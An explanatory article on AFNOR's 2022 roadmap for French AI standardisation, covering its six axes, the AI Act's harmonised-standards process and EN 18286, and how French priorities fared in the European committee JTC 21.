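# AFNOR's 2022 roadmap for French AI standardisation

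## Why France commissioned a roadmap for AI standards

In spring 2022, the French national standards body, AFNOR (Association française de normalisation), published a strategic roadmap for artificial intelligence. It sets out which AI standards France wanted written first, grouped into six lines of work, or axes. The French state commissioned and funded the roadmap under the Grand Défi, a public programme to make AI secure, reliable and certifiable in systems where a failure is dangerous.

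European and international committees write the most important of these standards, and France is one country among many on them, so the roadmap was largely a list of what French experts should argue for. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Act relies on standards for much of the technical detail about high-risk AI systems. These systems, used in areas such as hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, must meet detailed requirements before anyone may sell or use them. The Act has been in force since August 2024 and, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), will not take full effect until 2028.

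### How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

A voluntary standard sets out technical requirements, and methods for checking them, that interested parties have agreed on by consensus. Nobody has to follow it, but the drafting is strict so that a company claiming to follow it knows exactly what it has promised. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the convention that European drafters use: "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility.

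EU law attaches legal consequences to some standards. The practice dates from 1985, when, according to the European Ombudsman, the New Approach limited legislation to essential requirements. Standards fill in the rest, and the AI Act works the same way. For example, it requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, and the European standard EN 18286 specifies what that involves. EN 18286 is the first AI Act standard to have gone from the Commission's order to legal effect.

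The process starts when the Commission sends the European standards bodies a standardisation request, which sets out which provisions of a law need standards, of what kind and by when. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, dates the request for the AI Act to May 2023. It covered ten subjects and went to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Experts apply to join it through their national standards body, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In France, that body is AFNOR. Commission officials attend the meetings as counsellors and try to catch problems early, but they do not draft. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to provisions of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the match.

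The draft then goes to the national standards bodies for a vote and comments. For EN 18286, this enquiry ran for twelve weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Organisations with liaison status, such as the European Trade Union Confederation, could also comment. CEN and CENELEC adopted the finished text on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records the last step on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision on the standard appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The process took almost three and a half years from request to citation.

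A standard brings a legal benefit only once it is cited. Between July and October 2026, a company could follow EN 18286 fully and gain no such benefit. Since its citation in October, EN 18286 has been a harmonised standard in the full sense, and following it brings a presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Following a standard on quality management therefore creates no presumption that a provider's training data meet the Act's requirements.

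If a provider has followed the cited standard, authorities may still show that its product breaks the law, but the presumption puts the burden of proof on them. A provider with no standard to point to must defend its own method line by line, as Bisconti and Galisai put it.

The main reason for a national standards body to help write harmonised standards is the influence it gains over what the regulation requires in practice. AFNOR and the French AI collective Hub France IA argued in Hub France IA's *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA* that those who help write the standards decide what will become the regulation's de facto requirements. Both organisations were trying to recruit experts at the time, and "de facto" slightly overstates the point because a provider can still prove compliance another way, though it then bears the burden of proof.

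Such influence also raises the question of who can see how the standards are drafted. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission has also proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, on which the whole procedure rests (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

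### Three committees

French experts work on AI standards at three levels, according to a 2022 report by InCyber, a digital security news site. At the national level, they work in AFNOR's AI committee. Louis Morilhat, who worked on the Grand Défi at AFNOR, described the committee's job as defining and promoting the French position and drawing attention to French initiatives. At the European level, they work in JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. At the international level, they work in SC 42, the joint AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC. SC 42 runs the two bodies' AI programme and advises their other committees on AI, according to Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Luxembourg government data sheet.

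Under agreements such as the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, a European standard may refer to an international one or adopt it whole, and the European Commission prefers to build on international standards where they fit the law. A definition that French experts secure in SC 42 can therefore become part of a European standard. Where the international text does not fit the AI Act, JTC 21 has to write something new, and that makes it the most important committee for a company selling in Europe. Caroline de Condé, who led the standards project of the Grand Défi at AFNOR, told InCyber that the aim was to bring the roadmap's national strategy as close as possible to the European and global ones. The roadmap was probably also meant to help French experts win arguments abroad, which sounds like a more ambitious aim.

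### The Grand Défi and its director's argument

The French government uses Grands Défis ("great challenges") to fund breakthrough innovation in fields it regards as strategic. The General Secretariat for Investment, an office under the prime minister, ran the Grand Défi on AI. The money came from the Programme d'investissements d'avenir, a long-standing investment programme, and from the recovery plan France Relance.

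Its director, Julien Chiaroni, set out the reasoning in March 2021, a month before the Commission proposed the AI Act. *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d'intelligence artificielle* (Chiaroni, 2021) starts from deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI. One can examine the data that go in and the results that come out, but not what happens in between. The user therefore does not know how the system works and, worse from an engineer's point of view, the designer does not know how to guarantee that it works well.

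Chiaroni was concerned with future industrial products, such as self-driving vehicles, pilot assistance, help with medical diagnosis and industrial control, where a wrong decision, unlike a poor film recommendation, can injure or kill. He noted that tampering with what a car perceives had sometimes caused it to drive against the traffic. He argued that AI would not spread into such products without guarantees. CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* describes a later example from Renault. The company had already established that an AI system could inspect the welds on vehicle frames, but its quality managers were reluctant to use it at stations where an operator did the checking, especially for critical welds.

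Chiaroni argued for certifying the whole system, not just the algorithm. An algorithm comes with the data it learned from and the electronics it runs on, and its behaviour depends heavily on the data. It also depends on the setting in which people use the system, which can change over the product's life. Five years later, Bisconti and Galisai take much the same view. They add that a horizontal standard, which covers AI in every sector, can prescribe methods and records but cannot set the acceptable level of performance, because a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Vertical standards, each for a single sector, have to set that level.

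Testing is hard for related reasons. A deep-learning system is in effect a function estimated from data, so testers must determine whether the data cover the conditions of use, which measures suit the task and how many tests are enough. Chiaroni wanted much more use of simulation, but he recognised that somebody must first qualify the simulator and show that its tests are repeatable before a regulator can accept the results as evidence.

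The article turns to standards near the end and argues for them only briefly. Chiaroni called them essential to trustworthy AI, tied them to digital sovereignty and to the needs of sectors such as health and transport, and listed a few texts that ISO was working on. He added that some countries were already publishing roadmaps, most recently Germany, whose standards institute DIN had released one in November 2020. He did not say why France should have its own, but the German example suggests a partial answer, since a delegation with agreed priorities has an obvious advantage in a committee over one without them. French policy has since become blunter about such motives. The *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* (2026) describes voluntary standardisation as a political tool in its own right, "au cœur de notre souveraineté économique" (at the heart of our economic sovereignty).

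A serious objection is that AI may not be ready for standards. Standards depend on stable methods that give the same result when independent laboratories repeat them. Bisconti and Galisai concede that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, and that evaluation methods are still immature. A standard written too early might lock in bad methods. They reply that a standard can define how much variation is acceptable instead of demanding identical outputs, and that a legal duty to manage risk remains a general principle until someone breaks it down into tasks that an auditor can check. Chiaroni had reached a similar conclusion: broad principles are necessary, but manufacturers have to demonstrate that their systems respect them, as they already do in other industries. The case for standards seems stronger, at least for critical systems that companies were going to build anyway,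 because some rules would apply even without good standards.

The article names three problems: how to design AI systems safely, how to evaluate them, and how to create the standards for certifying them. The Grand Défi had a pillar for each. The first, on technology, was the Confiance.ai consortium. Nine companies, including Airbus, Renault, Safran and Thales, launched it with four research organisations in January 2021. It grew to nearly fifty partners and produced an engineering method for critical systems, along with more than sixty software components, about half of which it developed itself. After the programme ended in September 2024, the European Trustworthy AI Association took over its results, as IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI* explains. The second pillar covered testing and evaluation, and the third, which the state gave to AFNOR, covered standards.

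### From mandate to publication

AFNOR received its mandate in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act and a month before JTC 21 was created. The wording appears in slides that AFNOR's regional delegate Fabrice Fauroux presented in April 2025, Fauroux (2025), in *IA*. AFNOR was to create the "environnement normatif de confiance", an environment of standards that people can trust, to accompany the tools and processes for certifying critical AI systems. That sentence uses the language of Chiaroni's article and does not mention the AI Act, which suggests that the mandate grew out of the industrial programme and that the European law added urgency. By 2025 AFNOR was presenting the regulation and the standards as a pair.

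The state committed 1.2 million euros to the standards work, according to ActuIA, a French news site on AI. Fauroux quotes Chiaroni as saying that a market estimated at 50 billion euros was at stake for industry, but the quotation includes no basis for the estimate. Besides the roadmap, the state asked AFNOR to increase French influence on the standards that mattered to France and to build a community of contributors that would include small firms, start-ups and researchers as well as large groups, according to Hub France IA.

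AFNOR held a consultation in summer 2021 to decide on priorities, with 260 French participants from the AI field. ActuIA and Fauroux both report this figure without a breakdown, so it does not show how much small firms influenced the result.

AFNOR published the roadmap in spring 2022. ActuIA wrote on 25 April that it had come out recently, and InCyber also dates it to April. Hub France IA gives March 2021, which cannot be right because AFNOR did not have its mandate until May 2021 and the consultation came later. The date is probably a slip for March 2022.

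## What the six axes asked for

The first five axes of the roadmap concern what AI standards should contain, and the sixth aims to make standards easier to find and use, starting with a consultation platform. The descriptions below are based on summaries in AFNOR's April 2025 slides and 2022 press reports, not on the roadmap's full text. Each summary is a few sentences long, so it shows what France wanted to standardise more clearly than how it wanted to do so.

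### Axis 1: the characteristics of trust

The first axis covers six characteristics: security, safety, explainability, robustness, transparency and fairness, which includes non-discrimination. According to Fauroux, each needs a definition, a description of the concept, technical requirements, and metrics with associated controls. With these in place, a laboratory can test for the characteristic.

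To see how the steps work for robustness, suppose a factory uses an image model to separate good parts from defective ones. The model classifies 98% of clean images correctly but only 91% of blurred ones, and the permitted drop is five percentage points. These figures are invented.

Defining robustness involves a choice. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) cites a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which describes robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances. Chiaroni described it in 2021 as the ability to give correct answers even in unfamiliar situations or under attack. A model that scored 70% on both clean and blurred images would be perfectly robust by the first definition but poor by the second. ISO/IEC 22989 provides a shared AI vocabulary for drafting other standards (*Information technology*), but a shared term does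 not determine which property a regulator cares about. The factory example uses the first definition.

The description must then specify what has to stay stable and under which disturbance. Tamponi and colleagues call these "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". In the factory, the share of correctly classified parts must stay stable when images are blurred, perhaps by a vibrating camera. Passing this test would not show whether the system is robust to poor lighting or deliberate tampering.

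The technical requirement is that accuracy may be at most five points lower on blurred images than on clean ones. The metric is the size of that drop. The model scores 98% on clean images and 91% on blurred ones, a drop of seven points, so it fails. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 classifies comparison with an undisturbed reference set as a statistical method. It also describes formal methods, which give mathematical proofs under restrictive assumptions, and empirical methods, which rely on experiment and expert judgement.

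The controls must also specify the size of the test. With two separate sets of 200 images, the 95% margin of error on the drop is about 4.4 points, so the true drop could be anywhere from about 3 to 11 points. The factory could fairly argue that its model might meet the limit. With 2,000 images in each set, the range narrows to between 5.6 and 8.4 points, and the model clearly fails. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards should require confidence intervals for safety-relevant metrics and that laboratories should report how much results vary across runs and hardware configurations.

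A drop of seven points also sounds milder than it is, since errors rise from 20 to 90 per thousand parts. In an accuracy score, rejecting a good part counts the same as accepting a defective one. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a shoplifting detector, whose owner may tolerate false alerts in order to catch most thieves. A filter for children's videos should likewise block some harmless videos if that keeps the harmful ones out. The factory would presumably care most about defective parts that get through, and it could not learn how many there were from a standard that measured only accuracy.

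The example's weak point is the limit of five points, because none of the four steps shows where it comes from. Bisconti and Galisai argue that general standards cannot set thresholds valid in every sector. They would have the general standard define a family of tests and leave "hooks" where sectoral standards can insert their own targets. A clinical standard could then require minimum rates for detecting disease and for clearing healthy patients, and a rail standard could use the same tests with different limits. On this view, AFNOR's template still works for AI in general if the limit is left blank. It is unclear from the summaries whether AFNOR expected general standards to contain thresholds. French companies did see the problem. Hub France IA reports that participants in its workshops with AFNOR wanted general and sectoral standards to fit together without overlaps or gaps.

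Tamponi and colleagues show that even a sector may be too broad. They compare two studies that used convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image model, to classify medical images. The first was about detecting kidney cancer in tissue slides, and it tested robustness with six kinds of adversarial attack, meaning small changes to an image designed to fool the model. The second was about detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its researchers trained the model on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it partly on American ones. Both studies compared the same performance measure before and after the disturbance, but the tests had almost nothing in common. A vertical standard for medical imaging would therefore still have to distinguish between uses.

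The conclusion seems right, though it rests on only two studies. In its standardisation request, the Commission itself expects standards to offer at least a range of technical options that providers can choose from according to a system's purpose. Tamponi and colleagues propose adding a repository of recommended tests, to which providers could contribute new methods. The repository would help engineers choose, but the contributed methods would only be informative, and following one would not bring a presumption of conformity.

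Robustness is also one of the easier characteristics to fit into the template. Bias depends so much on context that Bisconti and Galisai call for testing it by scenario instead of relying on a single score. Explainability is even harder to fit because deep learning models are opaque. For bias and explainability, agreeing on a definition may be much easier than finding a good metric.

### Axis 2: quality and risk management

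The second axis concerns the company that builds or uses the system. ActuIA lists poor data, poor design and poor qualification (showing that a system is fit for its purpose) among the risks of any new AI application. Companies would therefore need systems for managing quality and risk. The axis relies on two standards that ISO and IEC were already developing, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems and ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management. According to ActuIA, they could spread worldwide, as the quality-management standard ISO 9001 has, and perhaps become harmonised standards in Europe.

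ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, has the same structure as other management-system standards. Its requirements cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, evaluation and improvement. A company first defines its objectives and its role, for example as a provider or user of AI. It then assesses the risks to itself, such as damage to its image or poor data management, and the effects of its AI on individuals and society. An annex lists controls, and the company must justify including or omitting each one in a "statement of applicability". Two certified companies can therefore have rather different controls.

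A product requirement, by contrast, applies to the system itself, as the five-point limit does to the inspection model. A management-system standard would require the factory to consider blurred images as a risk, make somebody responsible for it, record the test and act on the result. The factory could do all this well and still have a model that fails, at least until it finished the repairs, while a company with very poor records could produce a good model. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) write in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act.

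In their own experiment, the researchers rebuilt a system that recognises emotions in faces, originally part of an interactive art installation, and assessed it with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The first assessment found that the data contained too little information on race, age and other characteristics to judge fairness properly. Technical tests then showed that the system performed inconsistently. After the researchers changed the data and improved the model, it met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness, the only two of its six dimensions that they examined. An auditor who looked only at the organisation's procedures might have missed the problems with the data and the system's performance.

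Franck Gambelli, the health, safety and environment director of UIMM, the French metal industries' federation, argued in *Standardization regarding artificial intelligence* (2022) that the draft AI Act lacked the principle of risk analysis on which machinery safety rests. Under that principle, a manufacturer first works out what could go wrong, then chooses effective and proportionate measures, and repeats the analysis as the design changes. He called the draft's requirements "binary (0-1), absolute, abstract and authoritarian", and of little direct use to a design office. He also wanted the rules to be neutral about technology, because an employer needs a machine to do its job and its risks to be under control whether it runs on gears or algorithms.

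AFNOR and Gambelli agreed on the principle of risk analysis. Axis 2 calls for an approach based on risk management, and ActuIA's summary describes risk analysis as essential. Whatever one makes of Gambelli's reading of the draft AI Act, Article 9 of the adopted Act also requires providers to identify, estimate and evaluate foreseeable risks. The remaining disagreement is about where the analysis starts. ISO/IEC 42001 starts from an organisation and its AI, whereas Gambelli starts from a machine in a particular workshop, where it may burn or strike somebody, move too fast for the operator to follow, or frighten people. He wanted AI specialists to write the standards for the core technology and machinery experts to deal with safety in industrial use. Axis 2 does not provide for that second group, and his criticism of it is fair to that extent.

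The legislators later moved closer to his position. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, removed machinery from the products to which the Act's detailed requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, and that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can still rely on those for the AI Act.

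### Axis 3: human takeover and incident reports

The third axis calls for standards that keep people in control of AI systems. A person should be able to supervise the system and take over at critical moments, which ActuIA describes as moments when the AI leaves its nominal operating range. Axis 3 therefore depends on axis 1, because someone has to establish where that range ends. In the factory, tests with increasing blur could show how much blur lowers accuracy by five points. Beyond that level, the line should stop or send the part to an operator.

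A takeover also requires the system to detect that it has left its range, and the person to have enough time and information to act. An operator can put a doubtful part aside for an hour, whereas the driver of a self-driving car may have only seconds. Gambelli's point about the speed of machines is relevant because a stop button is of little use to someone who cannot follow what the machine is doing. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require interfaces that let operators inspect the main variables behind a decision, override the output and record what they decided. Such requirements are useful, but they do not guarantee that a tired operator will notice the problem.

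The axis also covers incident reporting. Companies would quickly share information about major incidents so that others could deal with them before they spread. After an accident, auditors would examine both the product and the standards it was based on. Examining the standards is unusual and sensible, because if a product met its standard and still injured somebody, the standard may be at fault.

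Such an audit depends on good records. Bisconti and Galisai propose tamper-evident logs that record synchronised times, inputs, outputs, the system's confidence and the model version. For remote biometric identification, the logs should also identify the people who confirmed a match. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Under the 2026 amendment, some of these reports go to the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, which passes the information to the national authority. These include reports on many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

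### Axis 4: who is competent to certify

The fourth axis concerns certification bodies. According to ActuIA, they would need to recruit and train staff and acquire methods and tools for assessing AI. They would have to check both that a company has proper processes for developing AI and that the product meets its requirements. These checks require different skills, and an experienced auditor of management systems may not be able to judge whether a set of blurred test images is representative.

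The AI Act requires more or less of this expertise depending on who carries out the conformity assessment. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the assessment itself, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. Hub France IA was therefore wrong to write in 2024 that notified bodies would examine all high-risk systems. The table combines Article 43 with the 2026 amendment.

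| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, with harmonised standards applied in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system, with standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring or critical infrastructure | The provider |
| AI in products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires |

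Common specifications, which the Commission can adopt in place of standards, can also allow providers of biometric systems to assess themselves. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, assessment by a notified body is compulsory only for the restricted part. For biometric systems intended for the police or for immigration and asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

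Standards create a presumption of conformity, and under the biometric rule they also determine whether a provider may assess its own system. Autischer and colleagues place their emotion-recognition system under this rule. EN 18286 alone is not enough to allow self-assessment. The provider needs a notified body unless harmonised standards or common specifications also cover the requirements for the system itself.

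For products, the existing product procedure includes assessment of the AI requirements and the quality management system. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the system. Quality control unrelated to safety does not make an AI system a safety component, so a model that only inspected paint finish would not become high-risk that way. It would count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

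The amendment also defines assessors' competence more specifically, much as axis 4 had proposed. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A new annex lists codes for the kinds of AI that a body may assess, with separate codes for machine learning on images, machine learning on text and generative AI, for example. The codes do not cover how to test a model. Bisconti and Galisai add that assessors will have to understand both general AI standards and those of the sector, and they warn of gaps where each authority assumes that the other is checking.

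Companies can also seek certifications that the law doesn't require. In 2022, InCyber listed a certification of AI processes from LNE, the French measurement and testing laboratory, and two private labels for responsible AI. Gambelli urged standards organisations not to make money from AI by "artificially stimulating the market for certification and training". The warning is somewhat justified, since AFNOR's 2025 slides present ISO/IEC 42001 certification as a way for companies to stand out. Stricter rules on certifiers' competence should at least make worthless certificates harder to sell, but would also increase demand for training.

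### Axis 5: simulation as evidence

The fifth axis concerns digital tools, above all simulation and the synthetic data it produces. ActuIA describes uses at every stage, from designing and training a system to testing and auditing it. A simulator can repeat a test exactly and change one condition at a time, which helps engineers understand why a system behaves as it does. It can also create situations that would be dangerous or expensive on a real road. AFNOR expected to need standards for qualifying simulations, including digital twins (software models of particular physical objects), and for making them work together. With compatible simulators, a certifier could run a manufacturer's system in its own test environment.

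A simulator can give repeatable results and still be wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the factory tests its inspection model on images blurred by software. The model scores 94%, a drop of four points, and passes. On images from a camera that really vibrates, it scores 91% and fails. The software may have blurred the images evenly in all directions, whereas vibration blurs them mostly in one. Repeating the simulation would not reveal the error. Using the same simulator for training and testing could make matters worse, because the model might learn the peculiarities of the simulated images.

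To qualify a simulator, Chiaroni suggested setting requirements for it, feeding it real data and comparing its results with real tests. A standard could specify which conditions to compare and how large a difference between simulated and real results to accept. The comparison is quite easy in a factory, where shaking a real camera is simple. It is much harder for rare and dangerous events, such as a child running into the road at night in heavy rain. Engineers need simulation most for these events but have the least real data to check it against. Good performance in ordinary conditions is some reason to trust a simulator in extreme ones, but how much to trust it is a matter of judgement.

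Writing about the design of digital twins, Gambelli called it "completely illusory" to expect the software to replace the mechanic. He argued that only the mechanic's eye can tell whether a process under way is still appropriate. That is probably too strong, since instruments detect many things that people miss. But somebody who knows the real process has to decide whether the simulation resembles it, and axis 5 would need such people to help write its standards.

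## How the French priorities fared in European standard-setting

Most of what the roadmap asked for could take legal effect only through JTC 21, where France is one delegation among many. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 plenary, according to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Judged by subject matter alone, the French priorities did well. Most of the ten subjects on which the Commission requested standards have a counterpart in the roadmap, and JTC 21 has opened projects on them.

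### Ten subjects and six axes

The table compares the subjects with the axes. The last column gives the status in July 2026 according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from ILNAS, Luxembourg's standards body. It also includes the citation of EN 18286 in October. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject of the request | Counterpart in the roadmap | European text |
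|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Axis 2 | prEN 18228, draft |
| Governance and quality of datasets | Partial: axis 2 treats poor data as a risk | prEN 18284 on datasets and prEN 18283 on bias, drafts |
| Record-keeping | Partial: incident reports under axis 3 need records | prEN 18229-1, draft |
| Transparency | Axis 1 | prEN 18229-2, draft |
| Human oversight | Axis 3 | prEN 18229-3, draft |
| Accuracy | None by name | prEN 18281, for computer vision only, draft |
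| Robustness | Axis 1 | None in ILNAS's list |
| Cybersecurity | Axis 1, under "security" | prEN 18282, draft |
| Quality management | Axis 2 | EN 18286, cited in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Axis 4 | prEN 18285, draft |
| No subject | Explainability, in axis 1 | None in ILNAS's list |
| No subject | Simulation, axis 5 | None in ILNAS's list |
| No subject | Access to standards, axis 6 | An overview of the AI Act standards, draft |

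ILNAS lists only 17 of the 35 projects that JTC 21 had under way, so a text missing from the list may still exist.

The resemblance proves little about French influence, because the ten subjects follow the articles of the AI Act in order. Risk management is Article 9, datasets are Article 10, and record-keeping, transparency and human oversight are Articles 12 to 14. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity share Article 15, quality management is Article 17 and conformity assessment is Article 43. The proposal of April 2021 already had these articles under the same numbers, a year before the roadmap was published. In a later amendment, the European Commission describes its original request as addressing "the key technical areas covered by the proposal". InCyber was already reporting ten themes in autumn 2022, so the roadmap had only a few months in which it could have affected the list. The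 simpler explanation is that French experts and Commission officials were working from the same text, since AFNOR held its consultation a few months after the proposal appeared.

The French priorities that the request does not contain are a better test. Simulation is the clearest case, since it is not among the ten subjects and ILNAS lists no European project on it. The draft on datasets deals with data collection and preparation, so it may cover synthetic data, but that would fall well short of a standard for qualifying simulators. ILNAS lists no European project on explainability either, although the international committee SC 42 published a technical specification on it, ISO/IEC TS 6254, in 2025. Incident reporting falls partly under quality management, because the Commission included monitoring products after sale in that subject. SC 42 is drafting a separate text on the data that an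 incident report should contain.

European work therefore followed on the priorities France shared with the Act but on few that were France's alone, as one would expect if the Act set the programme. This doesn't show how much French experts influenced the content of the standards, which matters more to a company than the titles.

### The projects that France led

Project leadership is better evidence, because whoever leads a project plays a large part in writing its first draft, and other delegations then have to argue for changes. In autumn 2022, Caroline de Condé of AFNOR told InCyber that France was behind two European projects, one to produce a unified approach to the characteristics of trustworthy AI and the other to produce a catalogue of risks. Hub France IA also describes both as French-led, but it wrote its report with AFNOR, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

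Both projects existed in JTC 21. A 2023 ILNAS data sheet lists them as "Artificial Intelligence trustworthiness characterisation" and "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management". The characterisation was planned as a European standard and the check list only as a technical report. A technical report cannot become a harmonised standard, so the French risk catalogue would have had no legal effect by itself.

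The trustworthiness project went further. In January 2024 it was still on the work programme, according to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), while the national bodies were voting on a new proposal for a "Trustworthiness framework". At that stage the framework was only meant to complement the standards that give a presumption of conformity. Its role later grew much larger, and StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts from an EU-funded programme, presents it as the answer to five of the ten subjects in the Commission's request, from record-keeping to robustness, and as a route to the presumption. The framework, now prEN 18229, probably grew out of the French project, since it took up the same theme and the same working group drafts it. If so, France started the text that is meant to cover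 half of the Commission's request.

Much less remains of AFNOR's idea, in axis 1, of treating all six characteristics the same way. In December 2025 the framework had one part on logging, transparency and human oversight and another on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, ILNAS listed three parts, one each for logging, transparency and human oversight. Accuracy and robustness no longer appear under the framework's number, though they may have moved to a separate project.

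Transparency is the only one of AFNOR's six characteristics that still has its own part of the framework. Security has a separate draft, fairness is now treated as bias management, and safety comes under risk management. The unified approach has given way to roughly one text per article of the law. This suits providers that have to show compliance article by article, but it makes contradictions between the texts more likely. JTC 21 evidently sees this risk, since it has set up a "technical coherence forum" to look for inconsistencies, gaps and overlaps between its working groups.

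The risk catalogue did worse. JTC 21 set the early contributions aside to finish the risk management standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. In July 2026 the check list still had no number. Setting the contributions aside was sensible under a deadline, since the Commission had ordered a risk management standard but not a catalogue. But the standard describes a process, and a small company following it for the first time would probably find a list of known risks very useful.

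France also had a place in the committee's leadership through Patrick Bezombes, who chaired AFNOR's AI committee and was vice-chair of JTC 21. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024) also names him as convenor of Working Group 1, the strategic advisory group. That group handled the response to the Commission's request and the general organisation of the committee's work, so Bezombes was well placed to influence which projects would serve which subjects. It is hard to judge how far he used the position for French ends. European committees expect their officers to put national positions aside, and a convenor who openly favoured one delegation would soon lose the trust of the others.

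### Language technology, outside the axes

French researchers were also active on standards for natural language processing (software that analyses or produces human language), which none of the six axes mentions. In *CEN-CENELEC JTC 21*, Lauriane Aufrant (2023) of Inria, the French national research institute for computer science, reported that the committee had singled out the field as needing its own tools, criteria and good practices. Experts had begun to list and define language tasks, and were starting to write a standard on evaluation metrics. They were also considering a taxonomy of methods, formats for annotating texts, and interoperability.

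The inventory has to come early because a metric makes sense only for a defined task. "Accuracy", for example, means different things for spam filtering and translation. A spam filter is either right or wrong about a message, so one can count its errors. A sentence usually has several good translations, so counting exact matches with one reference translation would penalise a system for choosing another good one.

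By December 2025 the inventory and the evaluation standard had become international drafts, ISO/IEC 23281 and 23282, which JTC 21 was developing jointly with ISO and IEC. The committee has planned the same pair for computer vision, with prEN 18288 for the tasks and prEN 18281 for evaluation, and its newsletter describes the two evaluation standards in almost identical words. The vision work seems to have followed the language work, or at least the same model. Aufrant describes the committee's programme and does not claim that France led it. But accuracy is the only subject of the request that the roadmap does not list by name, so French expertise may have influenced this work without any help from the roadmap.

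### Why the ISO standards were not enough

In 2022 it was reasonable to think that ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems and ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management might become harmonised standards. Bezombes (2021) had told a cybersecurity conference in February 2021, two months before the AI Act proposal, that most SC 42 standards would form the basis of EU standards. He allowed for separate European initiatives on safety, ethics and sovereignty.

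Those exceptions turned out to cover much of the Act's subject matter. By September 2024, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 had declined to develop its risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO and IEC. The committee's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) attributes this to "the specificities of the European context".

ISO/IEC 23894 became a European standard in February 2024, when CEN-CENELEC published the international text unchanged as *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024*. It offers guidance on managing AI risks, which any organisation may adapt to its own context. It is useful inside a company but unsuitable as proof of compliance, because it sets no requirements that a company could fail to meet.

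For the AI Act, JTC 21 wrote prEN 18228 instead. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* describes a process in which the provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work. The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk.

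Suppose the inspection model from the earlier example checks welds on vehicle frames. A factory that manages its own risks might worry most about rejecting good frames, because that happens every day and costs money. Under prEN 18228, the provider would have to start from the risk that a bad weld passes inspection and later injures a driver. This approach comes from product safety and is closer to what Franck Gambelli of the metal industries' federation asked for in 2022 than to the ISO text on which axis 2 relied.

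Similarly, the European Commission explains that it ordered a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves objectives and controls largely to the company, whereas Article 17 sets the main objective, compliance with the Act, and lists what the provider's quality management must include.

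The result was EN 18286, which applies to providers in every sector and covers governance, control over the system's life cycle and documentation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July with the words "This standard changes everything" and called it harmonised eleven weeks before the Official Journal cited it. Digital Policy Alert records that the citation came through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

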